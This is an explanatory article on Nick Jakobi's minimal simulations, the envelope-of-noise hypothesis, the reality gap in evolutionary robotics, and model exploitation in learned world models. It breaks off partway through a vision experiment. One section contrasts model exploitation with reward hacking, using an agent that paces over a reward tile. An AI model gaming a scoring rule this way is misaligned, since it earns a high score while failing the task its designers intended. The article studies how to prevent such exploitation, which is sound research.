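# Noise in simulators as a defence against controllers that exploit model errors: Jakobi's minimal simulations, learned world models and general-purpose AI

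## What does it mean for a controller to exploit a model?

A controller is the program that turns a machine's observations into actions, such as a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error, call it a policy. Engineers often find a controller by having a computer search through many candidates. Because real robots are slow and fragile, engineers tend to run the search in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and its surroundings would respond. No simulator is exactly right, and a controller can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

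In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, proposed varying the simulator at random, rather than making it more accurate, to stop controllers from exploiting its errors. A controller could then score well consistently only by relying on features that the simulator shares with the real world. Engineers now also train controllers in simulators learned from data, and controllers exploit errors in those too.

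### Simulators and the reality gap

The main argument for simulation is that testing on real robots takes too long. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment on a real Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. It took 65 hours to produce a controller that could drive around without collisions, with 100 rounds of testing at 39 minutes each. At that pace, behaviours that need thousands or millions of rounds are infeasible, and batteries run flat and parts break during testing.

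The argument against developing controllers in simulation is that they may not work on real robots. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it "a near certainty" that programs which do well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) later measured a large but partial loss of performance in ten runs of a search for walking controllers for a four-legged robot. The best controller from each run covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances also varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 425 mm against 55 mm in simulation. Roboticists call this loss of performance between simulation and the real environment the reality gap.

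Jakobi counted a controller's transfer from simulator to real robot as successful if the controller reliably did its task on the robot, even if it had behaved differently in the simulator.

### How a search produces a controller

Jakobi used an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure modelled loosely on natural selection. In his 1995 experiments with Husbands and Harvey, the search began with 64 random controllers, each a small neural network. To evaluate a controller, the program ran it in two trials of twenty simulated seconds, each from a random starting position. In the obstacle-avoidance task, the score for a trial rose with wheel speed and fell if the robot kept veering to one side. The controller's fitness was the average of its two scores.

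Each controller then bred with one of its eight neighbours on a grid, and fitter neighbours were more likely to be chosen. The offspring combined parts of both parents (crossover), with a few random changes (mutation), and replaced a controller in the neighbourhood, usually an unfit one. A thousand evaluations took about forty minutes on a workstation of the time. The procedure never took into account how a controller earned its score.

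Reinforcement learning uses more of what happens during a trial than evolution does. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the two approaches using noughts and crosses. An evolutionary method plays many games with a fixed controller and keeps only the win rate, so a winning controller gets credit even for moves it never made. A reinforcement learner typically estimates how good each position is and revises those estimates move by move. The textbook page *Evolutionary Algorithms* also describes this waste of information, but adds that evolution sometimes finds creative solutions that other methods miss.

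Both kinds of search use randomness of their own, which is easy to confuse with noise in the simulator. *Evolution strategies*, another family of evolutionary algorithms, add random changes to a controller's parameters. According to *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026), they do so once at the start of each trial, whereas a common family of reinforcement learning methods adds noise to the actions at every time step. This randomness helps the search try new things, but it does not change the simulator or its errors. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) notes that evolution strategies now scale to language models with billions of parameters.

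The choice of method matters less for model errors than one might expect, because either way the computer adjusts the controller towards whatever earns a high score in the simulator.

### Why optimisation finds errors

Suppose a designer has five candidate controllers and a simulator that misjudges each of them by some amount. The numbers here are invented.

| Controller | True score | Model error | Score in the model |
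|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −20 | 60 |
| B | 70 | +5 | 75 |
| C | 60 | −15 | 45 |
| D | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| E | 40 | +40 | 80 |

The designer sees only the last column and picks E, which is the worst of the five in reality. A, the best, ranks only third in that column. The errors add up to zero, so checking the simulator's average error over these candidates would reveal no bias. Choosing the highest score introduces the bias, because a high score can come from a good controller or from an error in the controller's favour, and the highest score tends to reflect some of each.

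Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that the chosen option is worse than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect also grows with the number of options. If three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average about 0.85. With a thousand such options it will average about 3.2, although the chosen option is still worth zero. A longer search therefore finds better controllers but also produces larger overestimates of their performance.

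The expected maximum of several uncertain quantities is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations: E[max X] ≥ max E[X]. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the inequality with an agent that can either stop, for a reward of zero, or go on to a state with many possible actions. Those actions' rewards vary widely but average −0.1, so going on is a losing choice. But some of the actions will give high rewards by luck in the first few tries, so an agent that trusts its highest estimate goes on.

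More trials correct for that sort of luck, because a controller that did well from a fortunate starting position will do worse from the next one, and its average will fall. They don't help with controller E if the simulator makes the same 40-point mistake in every trial. This kind of error matters for transfer to reality, and ordinary statistical care does not remove it either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in which no assignment rule could beat a random one. They then applied a published method that learns a model from past placements, optimises the assignments against that model and uses a model to estimate the benefit. The method reported gains of around 60%, which is within the range of published estimates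 for real refugees, 22% to 75%.

Their theoretical examples are perhaps more worrying. Large false gains remain possible even when the model is accurate on fresh data, was fitted to randomised data and belongs to a family rich enough to contain the truth, and the analyst uses a separate model for the final evaluation. This is because a small bias on past decisions can become a large one on the different decisions that a new policy makes.

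*Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes robots evolved in simulation as finely tuned to the simulator, including where it differs from the real world. For the walking robot that managed only 411 mm, *Crossing the Reality Gap* found many controllers that covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality. The search had passed them over because other controllers scored higher in simulation.

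### Hand-built simulators and learned forward models

Someone who writes a simulator by hand decides what goes into it, and so has a rough idea of what is missing. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists common sources of error in robot simulators, including simplified physical contact, wrong physical parameters, the power supply behind the motors, and the numerical method that advances the simulation through time. The designer will still miss some errors, and Jakobi warned that some artefacts, features of the simulator with no counterpart in reality, arise as by-products of the modelling and are hard to spot. But he also thought it rare for a builder to have no idea how inaccurate a simulation is.

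A forward model, which machine-learning researchers usually call a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers typically train a neural network on recorded experience to do this. They can then use it as a simulator by feeding each prediction back in as the next starting state. Nobody wrote the model's physics, so there is no list of what it leaves out. Its errors can be anywhere, though they tend to occur where the training data were thin.

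In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained forward models of small mazes on 500 recorded moves each. The models predicted between 84% and 88% of all possible moves correctly. To find where the models were wrong, the researchers trained several and looked at where their predictions diverged. In the maze that the researchers mapped cell by cell, the predictions diverged most in the regions where the models made mistakes.

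Optimisation makes thin data a bigger problem by moving the controller away from the states where data are plentiful. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ties model exploitation to this shift: the recorded data come from the states that an earlier controller visited, but the new controller depends on predictions for the states it visits itself. As the search changes the controller, the two sets of states overlap less, and a model that passed every test on the recorded data may have little basis for its predictions in the new states. Small errors also accumulate over long chains of predictions. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes the result as optimisation finding the regions where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

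Controllers do not always exploit their models' errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), by Michael Janner and colleagues, compared a controller's returns in a learned model with its returns in the actual environment on Hopper, a standard locomotion task. The returns were highly correlated, which surprised the researchers, who concluded that a controller may not exploit the model at all if the chains of predictions are short enough. *Dream-MPC* (2026) likewise found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step may explain this. Each comparison covers only one task, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they suggest that the danger grows with how far ahead the controller relies on the model.

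### Model exploitation and reward hacking

A controller exploits a model when it scores well in the model because of the model's errors, and so fails or does worse in reality. "Exploit" doesn't imply intention here. Controller E can exploit the simulator without representing it as a simulator, or representing much at all, as long as the search keeps it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a formal definition. Write R(x) for the expected score of controller x in reality and M(x) for its expected score in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two controllers, a and b, such that

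R(a) > R(b) and M(b) > M(a).

The definition requires that controller a scores higher than controller b in reality but lower in the model. In the table, A and E are such a pair, since A scores 80 and E scores 40 in reality, but A scores 60 and E scores 80 in the model. Only the order matters, not the size of the errors. A simulator that overrated every controller by exactly 50 points would give absurd predictions but still lead the designer to the right choice. A pair that meets the definition makes exploitation possible, but a given search may not exploit it. The same paper proves that practically every imperfect model has such a pair if the range of controllers to choose from is large enough.

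The paper also traces the term "model exploitation", which has no single origin. At least one paper used the verb "exploit" in this sense in 1996, and researchers in the early 2010s wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error", ideas they had taken from control theory. The phrase became established only after Janner and colleagues' paper and *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller that kept fireballs from forming in a learned copy of a video game. By then, roboticists had been discussing the same failure for more than twenty years under the name "reality gap".

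Reward hacking looks similar but has a different cause. The model may predict the consequences of actions correctly, but the scoring rule doesn't capture what the designer wanted, so the controller scores highly while doing badly at the intended task. The formal definition has the same structure as the one for model exploitation, but with two scoring rules instead of two models of the world.

A maze can illustrate the difference between exploiting a model and hacking a reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe an agent whose forward model wrongly predicts that it can pass through a wall and reach the exit in three steps instead of seven. The designer does want the agent to reach the exit quickly, but the prediction is false, so in the real maze the agent walks into the wall. Suppose instead that the model is perfect but the designer, hoping to encourage progress, gives the agent a point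 whenever it crosses a certain tile. An agent that paces back and forth over the tile forever is hacking its reward. It would score just as well in the real maze, whereas the agent that relied on passing through the wall would score far worse there than its model predicted.

Confusing the two faults can make the exploitation worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that a person asked which of the two routes does the task better may well prefer the one through the wall, since it is faster. Training on that answer reinforces the exploit, so the person has to judge instead which route is more realistic.

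They propose repairing the model with such judgements. Others collect more real data wherever the model has failed, or penalise the controller for entering regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. All these methods need a person or a measure of uncertainty to locate the errors. In Jakobi's proposal, the designer only has to know which features of the simulator can be trusted, and randomises the rest. Can randomness make a model's errors useless to the controller without anyone correcting them?

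## How much noise should a simulator have?

The idea of using noise to hide a simulator's errors is older than Jakobi's proposal. In a 1992 paper on evolving robot controllers instead of designing them, his Sussex colleagues Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey suggested giving a simulator more noise than the real robot has. As Jakobi and colleagues summarise the argument, the extra noise would blur the simulator's inevitable deficiencies, and a controller that could cope with this "envelope of noise" might handle the move to a real robot better than one evolved with only realistic uncertainty.

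Extra noise was one of several demanding requirements that Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) set for using simulators in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*. They wanted engineers to base the simulator on careful measurements of real sensors and motors, test evolved controllers on the real robot at regular intervals, fix serious discrepancies and, above all, include noise at every level. They recommended using neural networks that tolerate noise as controllers, and argued that small discrepancies between simulator and world "can be treated as noise".

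This last claim is open to doubt, because a controller can average out random noise but not a consistent error in the simulator. Extra noise may still favour controllers with wider margins for error, so experiments are needed to test whether it helps in practice.

Brooks had reason to be sceptical. He pointed out that real sensors at best roughly approximate what they are supposed to measure, and often measure something else entirely. Results before 1995 were mixed. Mondada and Verschure trained a Khepera controller in a simulator without noise, and the real robot behaved similarly but much less robustly, which Jakobi and colleagues put down partly to the missing noise. Yamauchi and Beer had more success with a larger robot, the Nomad 200. They evolved a controller in simulation to tell two landmarks apart, and it was right in 17 of 20 tests on the real robot, according to *Evolutionary Robotics*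 (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 2008). But these experiments used different robots, tasks and simulators, so comparing them can't show how much difference the noise made.

### The Khepera experiment

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey kept the robot and the simulator the same and varied the noise. Their Khepera robot had eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, that detected nearby objects and could also measure the surrounding light. Its motors were very accurate. The researchers acknowledged that such a robot is probably far easier to simulate than most.

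They wrote the simulator's equations from elementary physics and then fitted the unknown constants to measurements of the real robot. For each infrared sensor, for example, the program traced ten rays across a half-circle and calculated the reading as

I = Σ cos θᵢ (a/dᵢ² + b),

where the sum runs over the ten rays, θᵢ is the angle at which a ray leaves the sensor, and dᵢ is the distance along it to the nearest object. The measurements gave a = 3515.0 and b = −91.4. The model of the light sensors was more complicated, since it had to include reflections from the walls. The program recalculated everything ten times per simulated second. It left out features that the researchers judged unimportant, such as the height of objects, and it treated all sensors of one type as identical, which real sensors are not.

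For obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a square arena with 50 cm sides, without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. For light seeking, it started at one end of a longer arena and had to reach a desk lamp near the other end. Its score was one divided by the sum of its squared distances from the lamp at each time step, so a robot that approached quickly and stayed close scored highest.

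Jakobi and colleagues ran the search with simulator noise at zero, at the standard deviation they had measured on the real robot (the "observed" level), and at double that standard deviation. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, thirty in all. They then marked the resulting controllers out of ten, once for the quality of their behaviour in simulation and once for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it. The table gives the average marks they reported.

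| Task | Noise in simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The observed noise level scored best on both marks in both tasks. Averaged over the two tasks, the match with reality was 7.9 at the observed level, 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with doubled noise. Individual marks varied by about 1.5 points around these averages, so with ten controllers per level, a gap of about two points is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in behaviour marks are smaller (6.4 against 5.2 and 5.3) and could well be due to chance.

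Possible bias in the marking is a bigger worry than chance. The researchers did the marking themselves, and the paper mentions no precaution to stop them knowing which noise level a controller came from. They called the marks subjective and said it was unclear what an objective scoring system would look like.

The marks also don't measure how well the real robot did the task, which is what an engineer would most like to know. One controller from the noiseless simulator scored 3 for behaviour and 7 for match, so the real robot reproduced a poor performance fairly faithfully. Some of the advantage of realistic noise also follows almost from the definition of a match. Controllers from the noiseless simulator mostly moved more noisily on the real robot than in simulation, and those from the doubled-noise simulator mostly moved less noisily or responded less. The judges counted both as differences,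 whether or not they affected the task. These limitations may be one reason Jakobi later judged transfer by reliable success on the real robot instead.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that the experiment gave "(inconclusive)" support to the envelope-of-noise idea. In its favour, controllers transferred well despite the simulator's known deficiencies, including identical sensors and a simple noise distribution in place of the sensors' actual noise profiles. But Husbands and Harvey had proposed more noise than the real robot has. The doubled noise level comes closest to testing that proposal, and controllers did worse with it than with the observed level on all four averages. The experiment is therefore better evidence for matching the real noise than for exceeding it.

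### How controllers exploited the wrong amount of noise

Noise affected the evolutionary search as well as the match with reality. Jakobi and colleagues found that without noise, evolution tended to produce brittle "hit or miss" strategies, which scored extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. Each evaluation had only two trials, so a controller with such a strategy could easily get lucky starting positions in both. Moderate noise made these strategies miss more often, so they were less likely to survive. Doubling the noise made scores depend on luck again, because the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations.

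More trials per evaluation would have reduced the effect of luck, but the search would have taken longer. Harvey and colleagues had tried another remedy in a simulation of a different robot, scoring each controller by its worst run instead of its average. This brought average and worst performance much closer together, although scoring by the average had given better average performance, with very poor worst runs.

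Two of the Khepera controllers failed in a more instructive way. One was evolved in a noiseless simulator to avoid obstacles. Without noise, a simulated robot responds identically whenever it meets the same situation, and this controller always turned through exactly ninety degrees. Each turn lined the robot up for the next stretch, so it could circle the room indefinitely without meeting an obstacle, and it scored well even though it was blind on one side. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice. Its turns were slightly more or less than ninety degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it ran into objects it couldn't detect on its blind side.

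A little noise in the simulator would have exposed this controller's flaw, because small errors in its turns would have spoiled the circuit in simulation too. The other controller failed because its simulator had too much noise. It evolved under doubled noise to seek light, and it used two light sensors, one on each side. Each sensor drove the opposite wheel, so light on the left turned the right wheel and swung the robot left, towards the lamp. The design is sensible, but when the robot faced the lamp exactly, both sensors were only just lit. The neural network divided each reading into bands, and the lowest band was too weak to drive a wheel, so the robot could move forward only when both readings reached a higher band at the same time.

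In the doubled-noise simulator, random surges raised both readings often enough to push the robot forward. This did not happen often enough on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and occasionally backed into the rear wall. The judges gave this controller 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for its match with reality, the lowest mark in the study. Without it, the average match for light seekers evolved with doubled noise would have risen from 5.4 to 6.25, above the average for those evolved without noise.

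An invented example shows how doubling the noise can make so much difference. Suppose that, at the real noise level, a reading must rise two standard deviations above its average to reach the next band. If the noise in the two sensors is independent, both readings will reach that band together about once in 2,000 time steps, or once in every ten twenty-second trials. With twice the noise, the band is only one standard deviation away, and both readings reach it together about five times per trial.

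The light seeker needed the extra noise to move. This is model exploitation, just as the other controller's dependence on exact turns is. A designer who adds noise to mask one error can therefore introduce another.

Jakobi later explained why the search had not eliminated this controller. The simulator redrew its noise at every time step, but the amount of this within-trial noise was the same in every trial, so a controller could rely on it and still score consistently. Jakobi's solution was to vary the noise level and other properties of the simulator from one trial to the next.

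### Other tests of noise in the 1990s

Orazio Miglino, Henrik Lund and Stefano Nolfi also evolved Khepera controllers in simulation in 1995. They relied less on judges' visual assessments and compared each controller's fitness score in simulation with its score on the real robot. Their simulator used readings sampled through the robot's own sensors and motors. They found that adding what they called "conservative" noise could considerably reduce the drop in performance on the real robot. This agrees with the finding that some noise is better than none.

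Controllers evolved in an earlier simulator by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, also built from sampled sensor readings, had transferred badly, although a few more generations of evolution on the real robot produced robust controllers. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that the samples were too coarse, with perhaps too few readings at each point to measure the sensor noise that the simulator needed to match.

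Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, concluded from the earlier studies, including the Khepera experiment, that a simulator should match the real noise if possible and otherwise have too much rather than too little, because a learning algorithm may exploit false regularities in a simulator with too little noise. The Khepera marks only partly support this rule. Doubled noise beat zero noise on both marks in obstacle avoidance, but zero noise did slightly better on both in light seeking. The jittering light seeker also showed that a search can exploit surplus noise.

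Meeden's own experiments concerned the structure of the noise as well as its amount. Simulators of the time usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart and recorded them every second for a minute. With a bulb one foot away, the correlation between their readings was only 5%. It rose to 85% with the bulb two feet away and 98% in a dim room without a lamp.

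This matters for controllers that combine readings from several sensors. In the invented example above, two sensors with perfectly correlated noise would reach the higher band together four or five times per trial, even at the ordinary noise level. A simulator could give each sensor exactly the right amount of noise and still make both readings jump at once far too often or far too rarely.

Meeden tested whether the structure of the noise affects transfer by evolving controllers for a Khepera robot that stayed in one place and had to keep turning to face a light. Random disturbances knocked it off course every fifth time step. One simulator used independent noise. The other split the same total amount into an independent part and a part shared by all the light sensors. Meeden ran each version ten times at a noise level of 5% and ten times at 10%, tested the best controllers on the real robot,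 and then continued evolution there.

At the 5% level, performance dropped sharply with both kinds of noise when controllers were first transferred to the real robot. The drop was larger with independent noise, but not significantly. The difference became significant only after further evolution on the real robot, when controllers that had started with partly shared noise averaged 0.795 out of 1 and the others averaged 0.763. At 10%, controllers evolved with the two kinds of noise performed similarly, with final averages of 0.770 and 0.757. Meeden concluded that 5% was closer to the real noise in this task and that partly shared noise was more realistic.

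These results are in the same direction as those of the Khepera study, but the effects are small. Meeden also measured the correlations on separate light sensors rather than the Khepera's own, and chose a roughly equal split between shared and independent noise as a compromise.

More recent work suggests that matching the noise isn't always best for learning either. *Shhh! Less Noise Makes for Better AI* describes research at MIT, Harvard and Yale in which some reinforcement learners trained with little noise did better in a noisy test environment than learners trained in that environment. The researchers call this the "Indoor Training Effect". In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and colleagues found that the same noise level produced both the best behaviour and the closest match with reality, but they thought this was probably a coincidence.

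The 1995 study weakened Brooks's prediction, at least for simple robots. In a later survey, Meyer and colleagues, including two of the study's three authors, counted it among the results that had resolved some of the worries about simulation. But the method depended on measuring the robot, its surroundings and its noise, and Jakobi and colleagues doubted that this would work for much more complicated machines. Even on the Khepera, they had trouble simulating how the infrared and light-sensing modes of the same sensors interfered with each other. They still thought it necessary, at least for now, to evolve controllers on real robots when the interactions between robot and environment were more complex.

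## How does a minimal simulation work?

Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff raised a similar doubt in 1996. They argued that as robots and tasks grew more complex, a carefully validated simulator would either run no faster than a real robot or take so long to design that it saved no time.

In 1997 Jakobi proposed minimal simulations, which need far less modelling. The designer models only the few things that the task requires, as simply as possible, and randomises everything else. The method rests on what Jakobi called the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis: if the designer varies every part of the simulator in the right way, controllers that succeed reliably in it will also succeed on the real robot, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. Machine-learning researchers later adopted a similar practice called domain randomisation, which *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for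 Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces back to this hypothesis.

### Which parts need to be accurate?

Every simulator leaves some things out and gets the rest slightly wrong. Jakobi treated these as separate problems. He began with the omissions, observing that a simulator needs to be accurate only about things the controller uses. For example, if a robot senses its surroundings only by sonar, there is little point in modelling the colour of the walls.

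The designer therefore starts by choosing a base set, the real interactions between robot and environment that the simulator will model because they are enough for the task. It might include how the wheels respond to motor signals, or how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. Anything else in the simulator that a controller could come to rely on is an implementation aspect. Some implementation aspects are unavoidable, because the program has to return a value even where the designer has modelled nothing. For example, if the simulated robot drives into a part of its world that is hard to model, its sensors still need readings, and the designer has to make them up.

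Implementation aspects include artefacts and, according to Anil Seth's *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998), real features that are irrelevant to the task or too difficult to model. The width of a corridor is a real feature, for example, but a designer may not want a controller that works only in corridors of one width.

Jakobi called a controller base set exclusive if it relies only on the modelled base set, and base set robust if it tolerates the differences between the modelled base set and the real one. He argued that a controller with both properties will transfer to the real robot.

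To see why, suppose that the simulator models the base set perfectly and everything else badly. For a base set exclusive controller, this simulator is as good as a perfect copy of the world, because everything the controller uses is correct. Now suppose that the model of the base set has errors too. The real robot may then behave differently from the simulated one, but a base set robust controller will still do the task, which is all that Jakobi's definition of successful transfer requires. He compared this to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where a shooter whose aim is off by a metre will still hit the door. Most tasks allow less room for error, but controllers that correct themselves as they go can tolerate larger errors.

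The argument is hard to fault, but partly because a "base set robust" controller is by definition one that can cope with the simulator's errors. A designer also cannot easily tell whether a controller has these properties by inspecting its neural network. The method therefore depends on a further claim, that random variation during the search will produce controllers that have them. Jakobi presented the hypothesis as a methodology, to be judged by whether the resulting controllers work on real robots, rather than as a statement that one experiment could prove or refute.

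### The three steps

Jakobi summarised the method in three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulator that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by so much that no controller can score well consistently while relying on one.
3. Vary every part of the modelled base set from trial to trial as well, by enough to cover its likely errors but not by so much that successful controllers fail to evolve.

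The method works through the fitness score, which averages several trials. Suppose one controller exploits an artefact, scoring 100 when the artefact is present and 20 when it is absent. Another relies only on the base set and scores 80 every time. In an ordinary simulator the artefact is always present, so the search selects the controller that exploits it. If the designer randomises the artefact so that it appears in only half the trials, the exploiting controller's average falls to 60 and the search selects the other one. But if the artefact appears in nine trials out of ten, the exploiting controller averages 92 and is still selected. In this example the randomisation works only if the artefact is present in fewer than three-quarters of the trials.

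Jakobi set an even stricter standard for implementation aspects: the different versions of each one should have nothing in common, since a controller could rely on any shared feature. He admitted that this might be very difficult to ensure in practice, but argued that with enough variation, it would be much easier for evolution to produce controllers that ignored an implementation aspect than controllers that exploited a remaining regularity.

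The designer has to vary the modelled base set less, because the controller must be able to use it. Jakobi left the range of variation to the designer's judgement, and suggested basing it on how inaccurate the designer thinks the simulator is.

### Why the variation must fall between trials

Jakobi warned against simply adding a lot of noise to everything outside the base set, because a controller can rely on noise that is always there, as the light seeker in the 1995 study did. Within-trial noise with the same statistics in every trial is as dependable as any other fixed feature of the simulator.

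In between-trial variation, the program sets a property of the simulator at random when a trial starts and holds it fixed until the trial ends. Over several trials, a controller faces several different simulators, so it can't score consistently well by adapting to just one.

Variation between trials also resembles the errors that simulators make, which are often consistent throughout a trial. If a sensor reading has random noise of up to 50 units in either direction, redrawn at every time step, a controller can average 100 readings to reduce the typical error from about 29 units to about 3. If the sensor instead reads 50 units too high throughout a trial, averaging does not reduce the error, and the controller needs a strategy that works even with a biased sensor.

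Jakobi still wanted realistic noise within each trial, since real sensors and motors are noisy. He regarded this noise as part of the base set and recommended changing its level between trials along with everything else. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) later used a similar division, keeping masses and friction fixed during each trial and redrawing sensor noise at every time step.

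### A T-maze made from two corridors

Jakobi first tested the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the stem of the T, it passed through a beam of light from the left or the right. At the junction it had to turn towards the side the light had come from. Most robot behaviours evolved until then reacted directly to the current sensor readings, but this one required some form of memory.

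The simulator modelled an endless straight corridor instead of a T-maze. A corridor is easier to model, and because the Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, their readings would be about the same almost everywhere in the maze. Jakobi's base set consisted of how the robot moves in response to motor signals, how the infrared sensors respond to the corridor walls, and how the light sensors respond to bright versus ordinary light.

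In each trial, the simulated robot drove down a corridor and passed the light. After a set distance, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor and turned it ninety degrees, so that it faced a wall and had open space on both sides, as at a real junction. But it also had a wall behind it, where a real T-maze has the opening the robot came through.

Jakobi did not model the opening, but treated that part of the wall, and about 5 cm on either side of it, as an implementation aspect. When this stretch came within range, the sensors returned their maximum values in some trials, low values in others, and random values in the rest. A controller that used the wall behind it to choose its actions would have failed in many of the trials. It could rely on the wall ahead and the space to the sides, which the real maze also had.

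The program also drew the following properties at random at the start of each trial.

| Property | Range | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation aspect |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5° either side of straight ahead | Implementation aspect |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm | Implementation aspect |
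| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Constant error in wheel speed | Up to about 1 cm/s either way | Base set |
| Infrared constant a | 7.1 to 10.1 | Base set |
| Infrared constant b | 4.1 to 6.1 | Base set |

The wheel errors made the robot drift in a curve when it should have gone straight, so a controller had to keep correcting its course. The constants a and b determined how the infrared sensors responded to distance. A sensor gave its maximum reading if the wall was closer than b, and zero if the wall was further away than a. In between, the reading fell in a straight line:

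reading = maximum × (a − d) / (a − b),

where d is a rough distance in centimetres from the centre of the robot to the wall, adjusted for the sensor's wide field of view.

Although Jakobi described the variation in the base set as slight, it changed the readings greatly. With d = 7, the formula gives about 3% of the maximum when a and b are at the bottom of their ranges, and about 78% when they are at the top. The same wall at the same distance could therefore produce almost no signal in one trial and a strong one in another. A controller that steered by exact readings would have been useless, but one that turned away from whichever side gave the stronger signal could still work.

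The model could be crude because the variation covered so much error. The 1995 simulator had traced ten rays for every infrared sensor and used constants fitted to measurements. The new one looked up a distance in a small table, with the robot's direction rounded to ten degrees. Jakobi chose one constant in the distance adjustment "fairly arbitrarily and without accurate measurement", and he ignored momentum. The whole program consisted of 152 stored numbers and about 300 lines of code. He kept the sensors' within-trial noise close to its real level. He had advised varying that level between trials, but he does not list it among the properties that changed.

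The controllers were neural networks, usually with ten neurons, and each evaluation averaged ten trials of fifteen simulated seconds. The score for a trial was the distance travelled, plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way. A controller that ignored the light and guessed would earn the bonus about half the time, so it would have roughly one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly in all ten trials. With two trials per evaluation, as in the 1995 study, it would have had one chance in four.

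Successful controllers consistently evolved within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours on a workstation, whereas the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than seventeen months.

Jakobi then put one typical network on a real Khepera and ran sixty consecutive trials, twenty in each of three corridor widths, with the light on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half. The robot performed the task satisfactorily in all sixty. In the wider corridors its path varied more, and it sometimes had to turn through more than ninety degrees at the junction, but it still turned the right way.

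The test corridors were 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, while the simulated ones ranged from 13 to 23 cm. A third of the trials were therefore in a corridor narrower than any the controller had met during evolution. This was a mild test, since a robot in a 13 cm corridor could come just as close to one wall, though not to both at once. Still, the controller tolerated at least slightly more variation than it had evolved with.

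Sixty successes without a failure are strong evidence that this network worked. If the trials were independent, its true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 5%. The trials are weaker evidence of how often other networks from the same simulator would have transferred, because Jakobi reported real trials for only one network.

### Telling a triangle from a square

Jakobi's other test in 1997 involved vision and a much less reliable machine, the Sussex gantry robot. This was a camera hung from a motorised frame above a 150 by 100 cm arena. Software moved the camera as though it were riding on a small wheeled robot. The walls were black except for a white triangle and a white square on one long side, and the robot had to go to the triangle.

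Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task directly on the gantry, which took about 36 hours. Their controllers succeeded around 80% of the time, but only in certain lighting. Opening the blinds during the day made them fail. To encourage more robust controllers, the researchers hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies. The existing controllers failed completely under these "disco lights", and nobody had managed to evolve better ones on the real robot.

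A conventional simulator would have had to calculate how each lamp lit each part of the arena from moment to moment. Jakobi avoided this by using facts that stayed true however the lighting changed. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a camera pixel pointing at a black wall almost always read between 0 and 13, and one pointing at a white shape read 14 or 15, which was enough to tell the shapes from the walls. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could take any value, but they didn't matter for the task. The base set therefore contained only the way the robot moved and these two ranges for pixels that pointed at the walls.

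Within each range, the exact brightness was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the program chose one of three ways to generate it:

- Each pixel had its own random value, which changed at random times, on average every two simulated seconds.
- Each pixel had its own random value, which changed only when the robot turned.
- All pixels in the same range had one value, which stayed the same throughout the trial.

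If Jakobi had used only the randomly changing values, wall pixels would have flickered widely between 0 and 13, while pixels on the white shapes would have barely changed. A controller could then have found the shapes by looking for steady pixels, a strategy that would have failed in steady light. The trials with constant brightness made this strategy unreliable. Jakobi treated floor and ceiling pixels the same way, but over the full range from 0 to 15, so even their range carried no information.

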